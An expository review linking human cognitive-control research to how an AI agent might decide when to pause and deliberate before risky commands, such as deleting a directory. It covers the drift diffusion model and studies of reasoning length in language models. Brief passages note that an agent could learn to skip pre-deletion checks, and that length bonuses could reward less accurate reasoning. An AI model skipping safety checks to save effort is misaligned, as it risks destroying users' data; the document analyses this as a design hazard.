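The worked example assumed that the agent would act unless the check stopped it. Now suppose that it can also leave `data_old` alone, which is worth 0. Deleting leftovers frees space worth 40 units, and deleting live records loses 1,000. With a 5 percent chance of live records, deletion is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −12 units, so the agent should leave the directory alone. If listing the contents would show for certain whether the records are live, the agent could safely delete in 95 percent of cases, for an average of 38 units.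 After subtracting 10 units for the listing, the agent is 28 units better off, because the pause lets it delete leftovers that it would otherwise have left alone.

Computation that couldn't change an agent's choice has no benefit, however much is at stake. If an agent writes 500 tokens about the directory `data_old` without opening it, the writing may not change its choice, because it learns nothing new about the directory. The tokens still help if they lead the agent to notice something it had overlooked in its instructions.

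Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, connect this work to EVC theory. They treat control signals as choices of what to compute, so deciding how much control to exert becomes the same mathematical problem as deciding which computations to run. In both cases, the benefit is the value of the resulting action, and the cost includes the computation itself.

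### Learning the value from experience

Working out the value of a pause can take longer than the pause itself. People often have to suppress a habitual response within a fraction of a second, and Lieder and colleagues argue that this leaves no time to calculate the expected value of control (EVC). They propose that people learn to predict it instead. Their model predicts EVC by adding up features of the situation, the intensity of the control signal, and each feature multiplied by that intensity, all weighted according to experience, and then subtracting penalties for effort and time.

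Multiplying features by intensity lets the model learn where extra control helps. An agent could learn this way that looking inside a directory is worth more when other people share it, and that inspecting a directory more closely adds nothing if the agent created it a minute ago.

Lieder and colleagues tested the model on five published experiments. In one, people named animals in pictures labelled with the wrong animal's name. They were faster with new pictures of a species that was usually mislabelled during training, which suggests that they had learned how much control that species required. The model fitted the five experiments better than a simple associative rule or a rule that repeats whatever worked last time. However, Lieder and colleagues fitted many of the model's parameters to the same data, so the results are stronger evidence that it can produce these patterns than that it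 predicted them.

Learning can also mislead people into exerting too much cognitive control, as Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*. An agent might similarly keep checking every directory whose name resembles one that once caused trouble.

The model also learns partly by trying different amounts of control, which is harmless in a Stroop task. An agent that learned this way would sometimes skip the check before a deletion to find out what happens, so its designer would have to run those trials on copies of files.

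### Effort and reward in people

People seem to weigh effort against reward. According to Shenhav and colleagues, people prefer tasks that demand less control, and within limits they will postpone a goal or give up a reward to avoid a demanding task. The EVC equation assumes that mental effort has a cost for people but doesn't explain why.

Rewards can encourage people to exert more mental control despite its cost. In a Stroop experiment that Lieder and colleagues modelled, participants could earn money for naming two of the four ink colours. They became faster and more accurate at naming those colours when the word spelled a different colour. In a 2009 brain-scanning experiment, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) was higher on harder trials and in blocks of trials with larger rewards. Activity rose with the block's reward level even on trials that offered no bonus, so it did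 not simply follow the payoff of each response. Yee, reviewing work on motivation, cautions that incentives can improve some parts of decision-making and impair others.

Reward can also teach people to use less control. In a flanker experiment with random rewards, people responded faster on a congruent trial that followed another congruent trial if the earlier one had been rewarded. After an incongruent trial, reward had the opposite effect. Lieder and colleagues suggest this happens because reward reinforces whatever amount of control the person has just used. If so, a designer who rewards an agent for quick successes on safe tasks may teach it to skip checks on dangerous ones.

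These findings are consistent with people comparing costs and benefits, but they give little support to the EVC equation in particular, because any theory in which people dislike effort and want rewards would predict most of them.

### The dispute over the theory

The EVC theory is broad enough to fit results that point in opposite directions. Several brain-scanning studies found less ACC activity on an incongruent trial if the previous trial was also incongruent, which is consistent with the ACC monitoring conflict. In 2012, Sheth and colleagues recorded single neurons in the ACC of patients undergoing surgery there and found more firing on such trials, which is consistent with the ACC specifying control. Shenhav and colleagues say the theory fits both patterns because it gives the ACC both functions, but they acknowledge that the difference in results between the two methods needs explaining.

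Sheth and colleagues also found that the congruency sequence effect disappeared after the operation, which damaged part of the ACC. This suggests that the ACC helps adjust control from trial to trial, but it does not show that the ACC calculates costs and benefits.

*Testing competing models of dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (Vassena, Deraeve and Alexander, 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2020) tested the theory more directly against the predicted response-outcome model, in which the ACC signals surprise. Twenty-three volunteers learned the point values of eight abstract images. In a scanner, they saw a pair of images on each side of the screen and had to choose a side quickly. They earned the points for one of the two images on that side, picked at random.

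The theories predict different curves as the difference in value between the two options changes. Vassena and colleagues derived two curves from the EVC theory. Under its equations alone, control becomes more valuable as one option becomes better than the other, which gives a U shape. The theory's proponents had also suggested that very easy choices need little control, and including that idea gives an M. The surprise model predicts a W. Near ties are surprising because people partly intended to choose the other option, and very unequal choices are surprising because they are rare.

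ACC activity followed the W-shaped pattern. In *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control*, Alexander and Vassena add that they found no brain region that matched the EVC prediction. Vassena and colleagues concede that combining the EVC theory with a signal for difficult choices could also produce a W, but they object that it's unclear what result would count against such a combination.

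Defenders of the EVC theory reply that the experiment tested a new version of it, with a kind of control that people may not have used. The published analysis had found that volunteers needed less evidence before committing to a difficult choice, apparently to beat the 750-millisecond deadline. The EVC predictions for the brain depended on this adjustment. In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalysed the choices, but let the better image in each pair count for more, let the total value on offer matter, and let the required evidence fall as the deadline approached, however hard the choice was.

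The revised analysis fitted the choices much better, and it suggested that volunteers required, if anything, slightly more evidence for difficult choices. Ritz and colleagues then simulated choices from a model that never adjusts its threshold to the options. When they applied the earlier kind of analysis to these choices, they still found lower thresholds for difficult ones. The apparent sign of control could therefore be an artefact of the analysis.

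This weakens the test but doesn't explain the brain scans, which Ritz and colleagues did not reanalyse. They argue that any theory in which the ACC monitors conflict and surprise could explain the W, including EVC. If that is right, the scans aren't evidence for EVC over its rivals either. The W may not even be specific to the ACC, since the review *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* notes the same pattern in lateral prefrontal and parietal regions. The evidence is still divided, though. *Action-value processing underlies the role of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* compared three models using data from people regulating their emotions, and concluded in favour of action value, the quantity it used to represent EVC.

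The arithmetic in the worked example would hold even if no brain region performed it, so it doesn't depend on this dispute. But one of Ritz and colleagues' objections matters to a designer. They point out that setting control according to the values of the options makes little sense if the purpose of the decision is to find those values. Likewise, an agent that already knew whether its command was wrong would not need a check. A pause rule therefore has to rely on information available before the check, such as the kind of command, the model's uncertainty and the record of past errors.

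### Training models to weigh the cost of reasoning

De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train language models. They score a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the log probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. Raising that probability from 20 to 80 percent gives a benefit of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Raising it from 80 to 99 percent gives a benefit of only about 0.21, which is less likely to exceed the penalty for a long chain.

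Unlike expected value, this score is the same (1.39) for a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent as for a rise from 20 to 80 percent, although the smaller rise prevents far fewer errors.

In each of five training rounds, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average scores. The questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, an earlier method that keeps only reasoning that leads to the right answer, whatever its length. Their method used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens with similar or slightly higher accuracy. The trained models also wrote less on questions they could already answer without reasoning, so they had learned to adjust the length of their reasoning to the question.

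Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that this method makes better use of a model's existing reasoning but adds no new component to monitor that reasoning. They propose, but have not tested, a framework that assesses a task's difficulty before the model starts to write, because models that commit early to a poor approach rarely recover.

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, does separate control from reasoning. It trains a small model to supervise a larger one whose weights stay fixed. At the ends of paragraphs, the small model processes the latest reasoning and selects one of four actions for the larger model: continue, be concise, skip to the essential steps, or conclude.

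The system makes eight attempts at each problem during training. A wrong answer scores −1. A correct answer scores 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, with the full bonus going to the shortest correct attempt and none to the longest. If three correct attempts use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

The table gives average results for both methods. It compares rational metareasoning with STaR, and the accuracy scores for that comparison are rescaled averages. It compares MetaCtrl with the same model running without a controller, on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

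| Method | Model | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with the method | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational metareasoning | Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 23% |
| Rational metareasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 32% |
| MetaCtrl | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| MetaCtrl | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| MetaCtrl | Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
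| MetaCtrl | Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

Wen and colleagues trained the controller only with the 7B model, so the other three rows show that it also works with other models. The token savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are less certain. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 7B model's rise from 50 to 56.7 percent is two more correct answers. When Wen and colleagues gave correct answers a somewhat larger reward, accuracy on that benchmark fell to between 40 and 44 percent.

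Large general-purpose models were worse at the controller's job without training. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 85.2 to 76.4 percent, because GPT-5.6-Luna often cut short the reasoning on difficult problems. MetaCtrl's controller had the same tendency before training. On the hardest problems, it let the reasoning continue without comment 0.6 percent of the time before training and 77.2 percent of the time after. A designer therefore can't assume that a capable model will be good at judging when further thought is worthwhile.

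### Putting a price on harm

Both methods penalize token use, but neither accounts for how much harm an error would do. MetaCtrl deducts the same amount for every wrong answer, and rational metareasoning uses only the probability of the correct one. This is reasonable for exam questions, where one mistake is about as bad as another. But it gives a controller no basis for treating a deletion differently from a code comment with the same chance of error.

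MetaCtrl's reward can also favor faster reasoning that is considerably less accurate. Suppose the longest reasoning is right 90 percent of the time and earns no bonus, for an average reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.80. If the shortest reasoning earns the full bonus for every correct answer, it gets a higher reward even if it is right only 73 percent of the time, since 0.73 × 1.5 − 0.27 × 1 is about 0.83. Weakening the penalty for errors or raising the bonus allows an even larger loss of accuracy, and in Wen and colleagues' tests both changes shortened the reasoning further and lowered accuracy. A user might accept this when the model is drafting an email but not when it is deleting something.

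A designer could make the penalty depend on the consequences, with −1 for a bad comment and −1,000 for lost records. The training examples would need to pair the same level of uncertainty with different stakes, or the controller could learn to ignore the stakes. The controller would also need more actions, since MetaCtrl's can leave the reasoning alone or shorten it but cannot request a directory listing or a second opinion.

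Rare disasters would be hard to learn from here too. If one attempt in 100 ended in a serious loss, and attempts were independent, about 92 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no serious loss. From those groups, the controller would learn only that skipping the check saves time. A designer could add extra disasters to the training, but would then have to correct for their inflated frequency.

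It may be simpler to leave estimates of harm out of the training. A trained controller could manage the length of the reasoning, while a separate program applied the cost formula to each command, using a table of estimated losses from deletions, payments and changes to access permissions. Someone would still have to measure what share of errors each check catches, because a check that catches 2 percent can require as much computation as one that catches 60 percent.

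## Setting how long to deliberate

The worked example used a fixed penalty of 10 units for each check, but pauses vary in length. An agent that has stopped before deleting `data_old` might write 50 tokens about the decision or 5,000. People face a similar speed-accuracy tradeoff. They usually make fewer mistakes when they take longer over each choice, but they get through fewer choices. Psychologists' standard model of the tradeoff predicts both the error rate and the time taken. It assumes that the noise in each new piece of evidence is independent of what came before, but a language model's reasoning often violates that assumption.

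### The drift diffusion model

In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of the dots move at random, a few move together to the left or the right, and the person has to say which. A brief glimpse is unreliable, so people do better if they combine what they see over time. The drift diffusion model represents this as a running total, x, which starts at zero. Evidence for one answer raises the total and evidence for the other lowers it. The person responds when the total reaches an upper threshold, z, or a lower one, −z. Over a short time dt, it changes by

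dx = A dt + c dW

The drift, A, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. The noise, c, sets the size of the random fluctuations, dW. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the error rate and the average time that follow from this equation:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

Tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows, so a decision with a high threshold z takes about z/A. Raising z lowers the error rate because the random fluctuations have more time to cancel out, but it also lengthens the decision. The formulas leave out the time a person needs to see the dots and press a key.

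The model is the continuous form of the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that Barnard and Wald developed independently in the 1940s. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each clue points to the correct one 75 percent of the time. Each clue then multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 3, so an answer with two more clues than the other has odds of 9 to 1. The test stops once the odds reach a chosen level. If the clues are independent, no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer clues on average.

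Recordings from monkeys doing the dots task fit the model. Some neurons in a brain area that helps control eye movements become more active during the decision, and the time at which their activity reaches a fixed level predicts when the monkey responds.

### How much evidence to require

The table applies the formulas with A and c both set to 1. It assumes 2 time units between decisions and one point for each correct answer. In the last column, each error loses 10 points.

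| Threshold | Errors | Mean decision time | Points per time unit, no penalty | Points per time unit, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 0.319 | −0.113 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 0.250 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 0.200 | 0.195 |

When errors lose no points, threshold 1 earns the most points per unit of time, because waiting for more evidence leaves time for fewer decisions. With the penalty for errors, threshold 1 loses points overall and threshold 2 does best.

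Those are the best of these three thresholds, but the formulas give optimal values of about 0.65 without the penalty and 2.3 with it. If the penalty rises from 10 points to 1,000, the best threshold rises only to about 4.8. Each extra unit of threshold divides the error rate by about 7, so an error 100 times as bad calls for only about twice as much deliberation.

Spending more time on a harder decision, meaning one with lower drift, is not always worthwhile. The next table gives the best threshold at two levels of drift.

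| Drift | Penalty per error | Best threshold | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.65 | 0.37 | 21% |
| 0.5 | None | 0.44 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.25 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 1.6% |

Without a penalty, the harder decision should take about half as long, because useful evidence arrives too slowly to be worth waiting for. With a penalty, it should take more than three times as long. If the drift is zero, waiting brings no information, and Bogacz and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to guess immediately. That works when an error loses few points, but with a penalty of 10, a guess between two answers loses 4.5 points on average. An agent with no evidence should then leave the directory alone or get information from outside its own reasoning.

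These figures assume that the evidence tends to favour the right answer. Bogacz and colleagues also analyse a version in which the drift varies between decisions. If the drift averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it points toward the wrong answer in about 2.3 percent of decisions, and no threshold can bring the error rate below that figure. In those decisions, a higher threshold makes a mistake more likely. An agent could be in this position if its only evidence about `data_old` is the name, which suggests leftovers.

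Results are mixed on whether people choose the thresholds that earn the most reward. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) report in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* that participants came close in some studies but were too cautious in others, particularly on harder tasks. Practice and feedback brought people closer to the best threshold. In another experiment, long delays after errors made people's usual level of caution about right. Bogacz and colleagues cite evidence that people care more about being accurate than about earning modest rewards. The time people take is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent should deliberate, unless the designer gives errors the same weight as people do.

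### How conflict may raise the threshold

A threshold can change during a decision. In *Hold your horses*, Frank (2006) proposed that conflict can raise it through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in the basal ganglia, which are a group of regions deep in the brain that help select actions. In Frank's neural network, this process has four steps.

1. Several responses become active together in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements.
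2. Their combined activity excites the subthalamic nucleus, which holds back every response. Frank calls this a "Global NoGo" signal.
3. The responses go on competing during the delay.
4. When one of them wins, activity in the cortex falls, the nucleus quietens and the winning response goes ahead.

Frank trained the network on four cues, each with its own best response. That response was rewarded 80 percent of the time for two of the cues and 70 percent of the time for the other two. Frank then presented one cue of each kind together. Intact networks slowed down and favoured the 80 percent response. Networks without a subthalamic nucleus responded as fast as they did to a single cue and chose the two responses equally often. They had learned the single cues as well as the intact networks had, so removing the nucleus affected only choices between strong competitors.

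Doctors treat some people with Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes in this nucleus. The stimulation seems to disrupt the nucleus's normal signals, so researchers can compare a patient's decisions with the stimulator on and off. In 2011, Cavanagh and colleagues made this comparison using the drift diffusion model. Normally, stronger slow-wave activity over the middle of the frontal cortex went with a higher threshold on high-conflict choices. With the stimulator on, the relationship reversed and patients chose more impulsively.

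*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, a review by Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024), reports that later studies have consistently found lower thresholds during stimulation. Three experiments used a task in which the position of a stimulus can conflict with the correct response. In two of them, stimulation increased errors on conflicting trials, but only among the fastest responses, as expected if stimulation removes a delay. The third had fewer participants and found a similar effect that was not statistically significant. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* found that stimulation reduced the usual slowing on difficult trials only when it came during a particular part of the deliberation.

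The nucleus may not control every change in the threshold. People sometimes require less evidence the longer a choice takes, and Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, found that stimulation did not affect this decline when there was no conflict, time pressure or reward. Parkinson's disease also damages several brain systems, so findings from patients may not fully apply to healthy people. Branam, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, stimulated the nucleus in healthy animals and also found that it influences decisions.

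Impulse control disorders become less common after patients receive the electrodes, although the theory might suggest they would become more common. Herz, Frank and colleagues reply that these disorders probably come from dopamine medication, which patients can reduce after surgery. In their view, acting before thinking and craving a reward are different kinds of impulsiveness, and stimulation increases only the first.

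The threshold depends on caution as well as conflict. In *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, Herz, Zavala and colleagues (2016) recorded directly from the nucleus and found that its slow rhythms predicted changes in the threshold before people responded, but the relationship depended on how cautious people were being. A pause rule could similarly combine conflict and caution by lengthening a pause when the agent's possible commands compete and an error would be serious. Close competition often means that the evidence barely favours either option. This corresponds to a low drift, which justified longer deliberation only when errors carried a penalty. A rule that responded to conflict alone would pause longest over choices between nearly equivalent options, such as "delete" and "remove".

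### More computation on conflict tasks

Researchers have also tested whether more computation helps models overcome conflict. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* reports tests of 47 models that accept images and text, using a set of 4,410 tasks. Some were Stroop and flanker tasks, and others used realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" written over it. On the simpler tasks, average accuracy was 85.2 percent when the two sources of information agreed and 56.7 percent when they conflicted. On versions that added a second conflict, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 29.7 percent.

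In this study, "computation" means the number of parameters (a network's adjustable weights), not the length of its reasoning. On the simpler versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks, larger models were about as accurate with conflict as without it, while smaller models did much worse. On the harder versions, small models guessed, while larger models did better than chance when the information agreed and worse than chance when it conflicted.

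People go through a similar stage when experimenters control how long they have to respond. In the first 200 milliseconds they can only guess. From then until about 400 milliseconds, they do worse than guessing on conflicting items because the misleading response is active and they have not yet overcome it. With more time, they recover. The researchers treat a model's size as the counterpart of a person's processing time, but even the largest models did not fully recover on the harder tasks.

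If the parallel holds for an agent's deliberation, a short pause could be worse than none, since it might bring up the misleading answer without leaving time to reject it. But the study can't show this, because the large and small models are separately trained networks, and the large one may do better because it has learned more. Researchers have to vary how much the same model deliberates to find out what deliberation does.

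### When longer reasoning stops helping

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) makes that comparison for models reading the orientation of symbols on eye-test charts. Operators timed each trial with a stopwatch, so the results include some operator handling time.

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, fast | 64.1% | 8 seconds |
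| Grok, thinking | 96.6% | 85 seconds |
| GPT, fast | 97.0% | 70 seconds |
| GPT, thinking | 93.3% | 104 seconds |

Thinking mode turned Grok from an unreliable reader into a good one. GPT was already accurate, and thinking mode made it slower and slightly less accurate. The right amount of deliberation therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a designer who changes an agent's model would have to measure it again.

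Accuracy can also peak and then fall within a single piece of reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tracked how accuracy changed as six models reasoned through four groups of benchmarks. Depending on the model, between 41 and 74 percent of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below that peak. Most of the later steps made no difference, but among those that did, the ratio of harmful to helpful steps rose as the reasoning went on.

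The drop in accuracy after the peak probably overstates what a designer could gain by stopping sooner. Any fluctuating curve has a highest point, and the end of the curve will usually be lower even if accuracy has no tendency to fall. A program also can't detect the peak as it happens without the right answer. A fixed limit wouldn't match the peak either, because the amount of excess reasoning varied even between attempts by the same model at the same question.

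*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured how much each increase in the reasoning budget added to accuracy and how often a model's answer flipped between right and wrong. Longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. The budget beyond which more reasoning was not worthwhile differed between models and was larger for R1-32B than for s1-32B.

If a model keeps reasoning after it reaches an answer, it may waste tokens without changing the result, or it may turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls the first verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking, and argues that making models more efficient does not by itself fix harmful overthinking. A rule that only limits tokens may stop a model before it has found the right answer or after it has abandoned it. To catch harmful overthinking, a program would need to save the model's intermediate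 answers and detect when they change.

### An answer that settles early

A long reasoning trace can make a model seem undecided after its answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this in three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time, which showed what answer it would have given at that point and with what probability.

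Confidence usually jumped in a single step instead of building up gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this largest jump the commitment boundary. The boundary often came after only 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer after the boundary, but this rarely changed the answer.

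Scalena and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the earlier text by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent when they altered the same share before it. The two conditions were not quite equal, because the second also removed everything after the boundary, including any text that might have restored the correct numbers.

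The reasoning before the boundary was often a real search, in which the model strongly favoured at least one answer and then dropped it. These traces averaged 688 tokens on one set of mathematics problems, compared with about 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Models that write out their reasoning therefore show something like the human delay under conflict, writing more when they consider several answers.

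Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise from a model's activations when its answer had settled. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. The probe fired too early in up to 21 percent of traces, depending on the model and task. MetaCtrl, the small controller that roughly halved the length of larger models' reasoning, may also have saved many of its tokens by cutting reasoning after the answer had settled.

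Late rechecking could still be useful despite the study's results, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had made the correct answer much more likely. That excludes most cases in which a model reasoned from a right answer to a wrong one, as well as those in which it settled on a wrong answer early and kept it. In the second group, a recheck that changed the answer would be useful. A probe can detect that a model has settled on an answer but not whether the answer is right, so it can help determine when to end a pause but should not by itself allow a deletion to go ahead.

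### Why an early error can persist

In the drift diffusion model, more time reduces errors because the noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next. A misleading glimpse of the dots has no effect on what the person sees afterwards, so later glimpses tend to correct it. But in a reasoning trace, each token depends on the ones before it. If an agent begins by writing that `data_old` holds leftovers from a build, it may then note that a build can be repeated, estimate how much space the deletion will free, and conclude that deleting the directory is safe. These reasons all rest on the first guess, so the conclusion has less support than it seems to.

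Bogacz and colleagues analyse a variant of the model that behaves in a similar way:

dx = (λx + A) dt + c dW

When λ is positive, the total moves faster in whichever direction it has already gone, so early noise has more influence than later evidence. However long the decision lasts, the error rate cannot fall below

Φ(−√(2A² / (λc²)))

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below v. With A, c and λ all set to 1, the minimum is 7.9 percent. In the ordinary model with the same drift and noise, a threshold of 3 already brings errors down to 0.25 percent, and higher thresholds reduce them further.

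Nobody has shown that this equation describes a language model's reasoning, but it does show that a process can gather useful evidence at every moment and still gain little from extra time. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, models often recovered from a wrong first guess, and Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no difficulty correcting errors inserted into their own replies. Even so, a designer can't assume that doubling the length of the reasoning will cut errors the way doubling the threshold does in the diffusion model. The designer has to measure accuracy at several lengths, on tasks like the agent's own.

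### When independent samples help

A program can recover some of the benefit of averaging by running the model several times on the original question without showing it the earlier attempts. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt has an independent 70 percent chance of being right. The program could take a majority vote over a fixed number of attempts, or it could follow the logic of the sequential test and stop as soon as one answer leads by a chosen margin.

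| Procedure | Chance of the right answer | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 | 83.7% | 5 |
| Stop at a lead of 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| Majority of 11 | 92.2% | 11 |
| Stop at a lead of 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |

The required lead corresponds to the threshold z, and a designer can raise it when an error would be more serious. Stopping at a lead saves computation, but the program has to wait for each result before deciding whether to continue. Running a fixed number of attempts at the same time may be quicker for the user.

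Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of being right and the same wrong answer takes the other 60 percent, a majority vote of 11 attempts is right only 25 percent of the time. Average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. A model that scores 70 percent on a test might have a 70 percent chance on every question, in which case voting would help on all of them. Or it might always get seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong, and then voting would change nothing.

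A model also tends to make the same mistakes in separate attempts. Scalena and colleagues compared the answers that gpt-oss-20b considered and dropped in different traces on mathematics problems. In a typical pair of traces, 71 percent of all the dropped answers appeared in both. These were intermediate guesses, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often final answers share an error, but it suggests that the attempts are far from independent.

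Even moderate correlation between attempts limits how much repetition helps. Averaging n noisy estimates with pairwise correlation ρ reduces noise as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten attempts are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than about 3.3. If the name `data_old` is misleading, ten attempts that all rely on it will share the same mistake. To correct it, the agent has to look inside the directory or ask someone who knows what it holds.

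## Choosing what the model does during the pause

An agent that stops before running a command can reread it, redo the step it doubts, start again or bring in someone else. These actions take different amounts of effort and can correct different mistakes. The agent may catch a mistyped directory name by rereading the command, but it can't find out what `data_old` contains that way. In research on people, slowing down after an error similarly does not necessarily make the next response better.

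### Whether slowing after an error helps people

According to the control account, which follows from the conflict theory, people slow down after an error because they have raised their response threshold. This should also make them more accurate, but the evidence that it does is weak. In one of the experiments described earlier, participants were less accurate after an error than after a correct response. That comparison may be biased against the control account, since a lapse of attention can cause several errors in a row, and people might have done even worse without slowing.

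*Post-error slowing* (Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues, 2009) instead proposed an orienting account, in which people slow after errors because errors are usually rare and any rare event briefly draws attention away from the task. To separate rarity from error, one experiment used a task so hard that most responses were wrong, and participants slowed after correct responses instead of after errors. In another experiment, they slowed after an occasional tone unrelated to the task. If slowing is a side effect of surprise, there is no reason to expect it to improve the next response.

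In *Neural Mechanisms of Post-error Adjustments of Decision Policy in Parietal Cortex*, Purcell and Kiani (2016) found evidence for both caution and distraction. Humans and monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. After an error, they required more evidence before responding but became less sensitive to that evidence. Purcell and Kiani suggest that the extra caution compensates for the loss of sensitivity.

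The formulas of the drift diffusion model show how these changes interact. The figures below are invented, with the noise set to 1.

| Change | Drift | Threshold | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Worse evidence | 0.8 | 1 | 16.8% | 0.83 |
| Worse evidence and more caution | 0.8 | 1.25 | 11.9% | 1.19 |
| More caution | 1 | 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 |
| Better evidence | 1.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 0.60 |

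When caution rises just enough to offset worse evidence, decisions take over 50 percent longer and accuracy stays the same. Without the slowing, the error rate would have risen to 16.8 percent, so comparing only accuracy would miss its benefit.

Better evidence reduces errors as much as the larger rise in caution does, in less than half the time. People seem to make this kind of adjustment too. Danielmeier, Eichele and colleagues (2011), in *Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Activity Predicts Post-Error Adaptations in Task-Related Visual and Motor Areas*, scanned people's brains during a task with distracting information. During an error, stronger activity in a region that includes part of the ACC predicted more activity afterwards in visual areas that process the relevant feature and less in those that process the distracting one. It also predicted a drop in motor activity that was related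 to slowing. The same error can therefore be followed by both refocusing and slowing, which are different changes.

Opening the `data_old` directory or rereading the exact words of the user's request gives an agent better evidence, while writing another 500 tokens about the directory mostly slows the agent down.

### What each option adds

The table lists an agent's main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

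| Option | Main cost | What it adds to the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the answer or command | A short verdict | A judgement of the finished text |
| Recompute from the suspected step | The rest of the reasoning | A different path after that step |
| Sample afresh | One or more full attempts | Paths that don't depend on the earlier text |
| Hand over to a stronger model | A larger model's computation | Knowledge or skill the first model lacks |
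| Ask the user | The user's time and attention | Facts that no model can look up |
| Stop | The value of the unfinished work | Nothing, but it prevents further damage |

The order can change, since ten fresh attempts may use more compute than a single step from a larger model. An agent can also combine any of these options with looking something up. Rereading takes little compute, but its benefits are limited. Gemma, for example, accepted most of its own wrong answers.

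### What "wait" does in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often reconsider without being prompted to, and words such as "wait" seem to mark these points. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of "wait" at the start of each paragraph. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average was 25.8 percent in reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4 percent in traces that ended in a right answer. A higher probability of "wait" is therefore associated with wrong answers, but perhaps only because hard questions can produce both hesitation and errors.

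*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether revision markers, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appear in response to the errors themselves. The researchers took the correct opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They then had a model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences.

The researchers repeated the test while the open model OLMo-3 7B was being trained with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model for correct final answers. The hit rates for any marker in the table can be calculated from the published values of d' and c.

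| Marker | Stage of training | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Start | 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any | End | 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" only | Start | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" only | End | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

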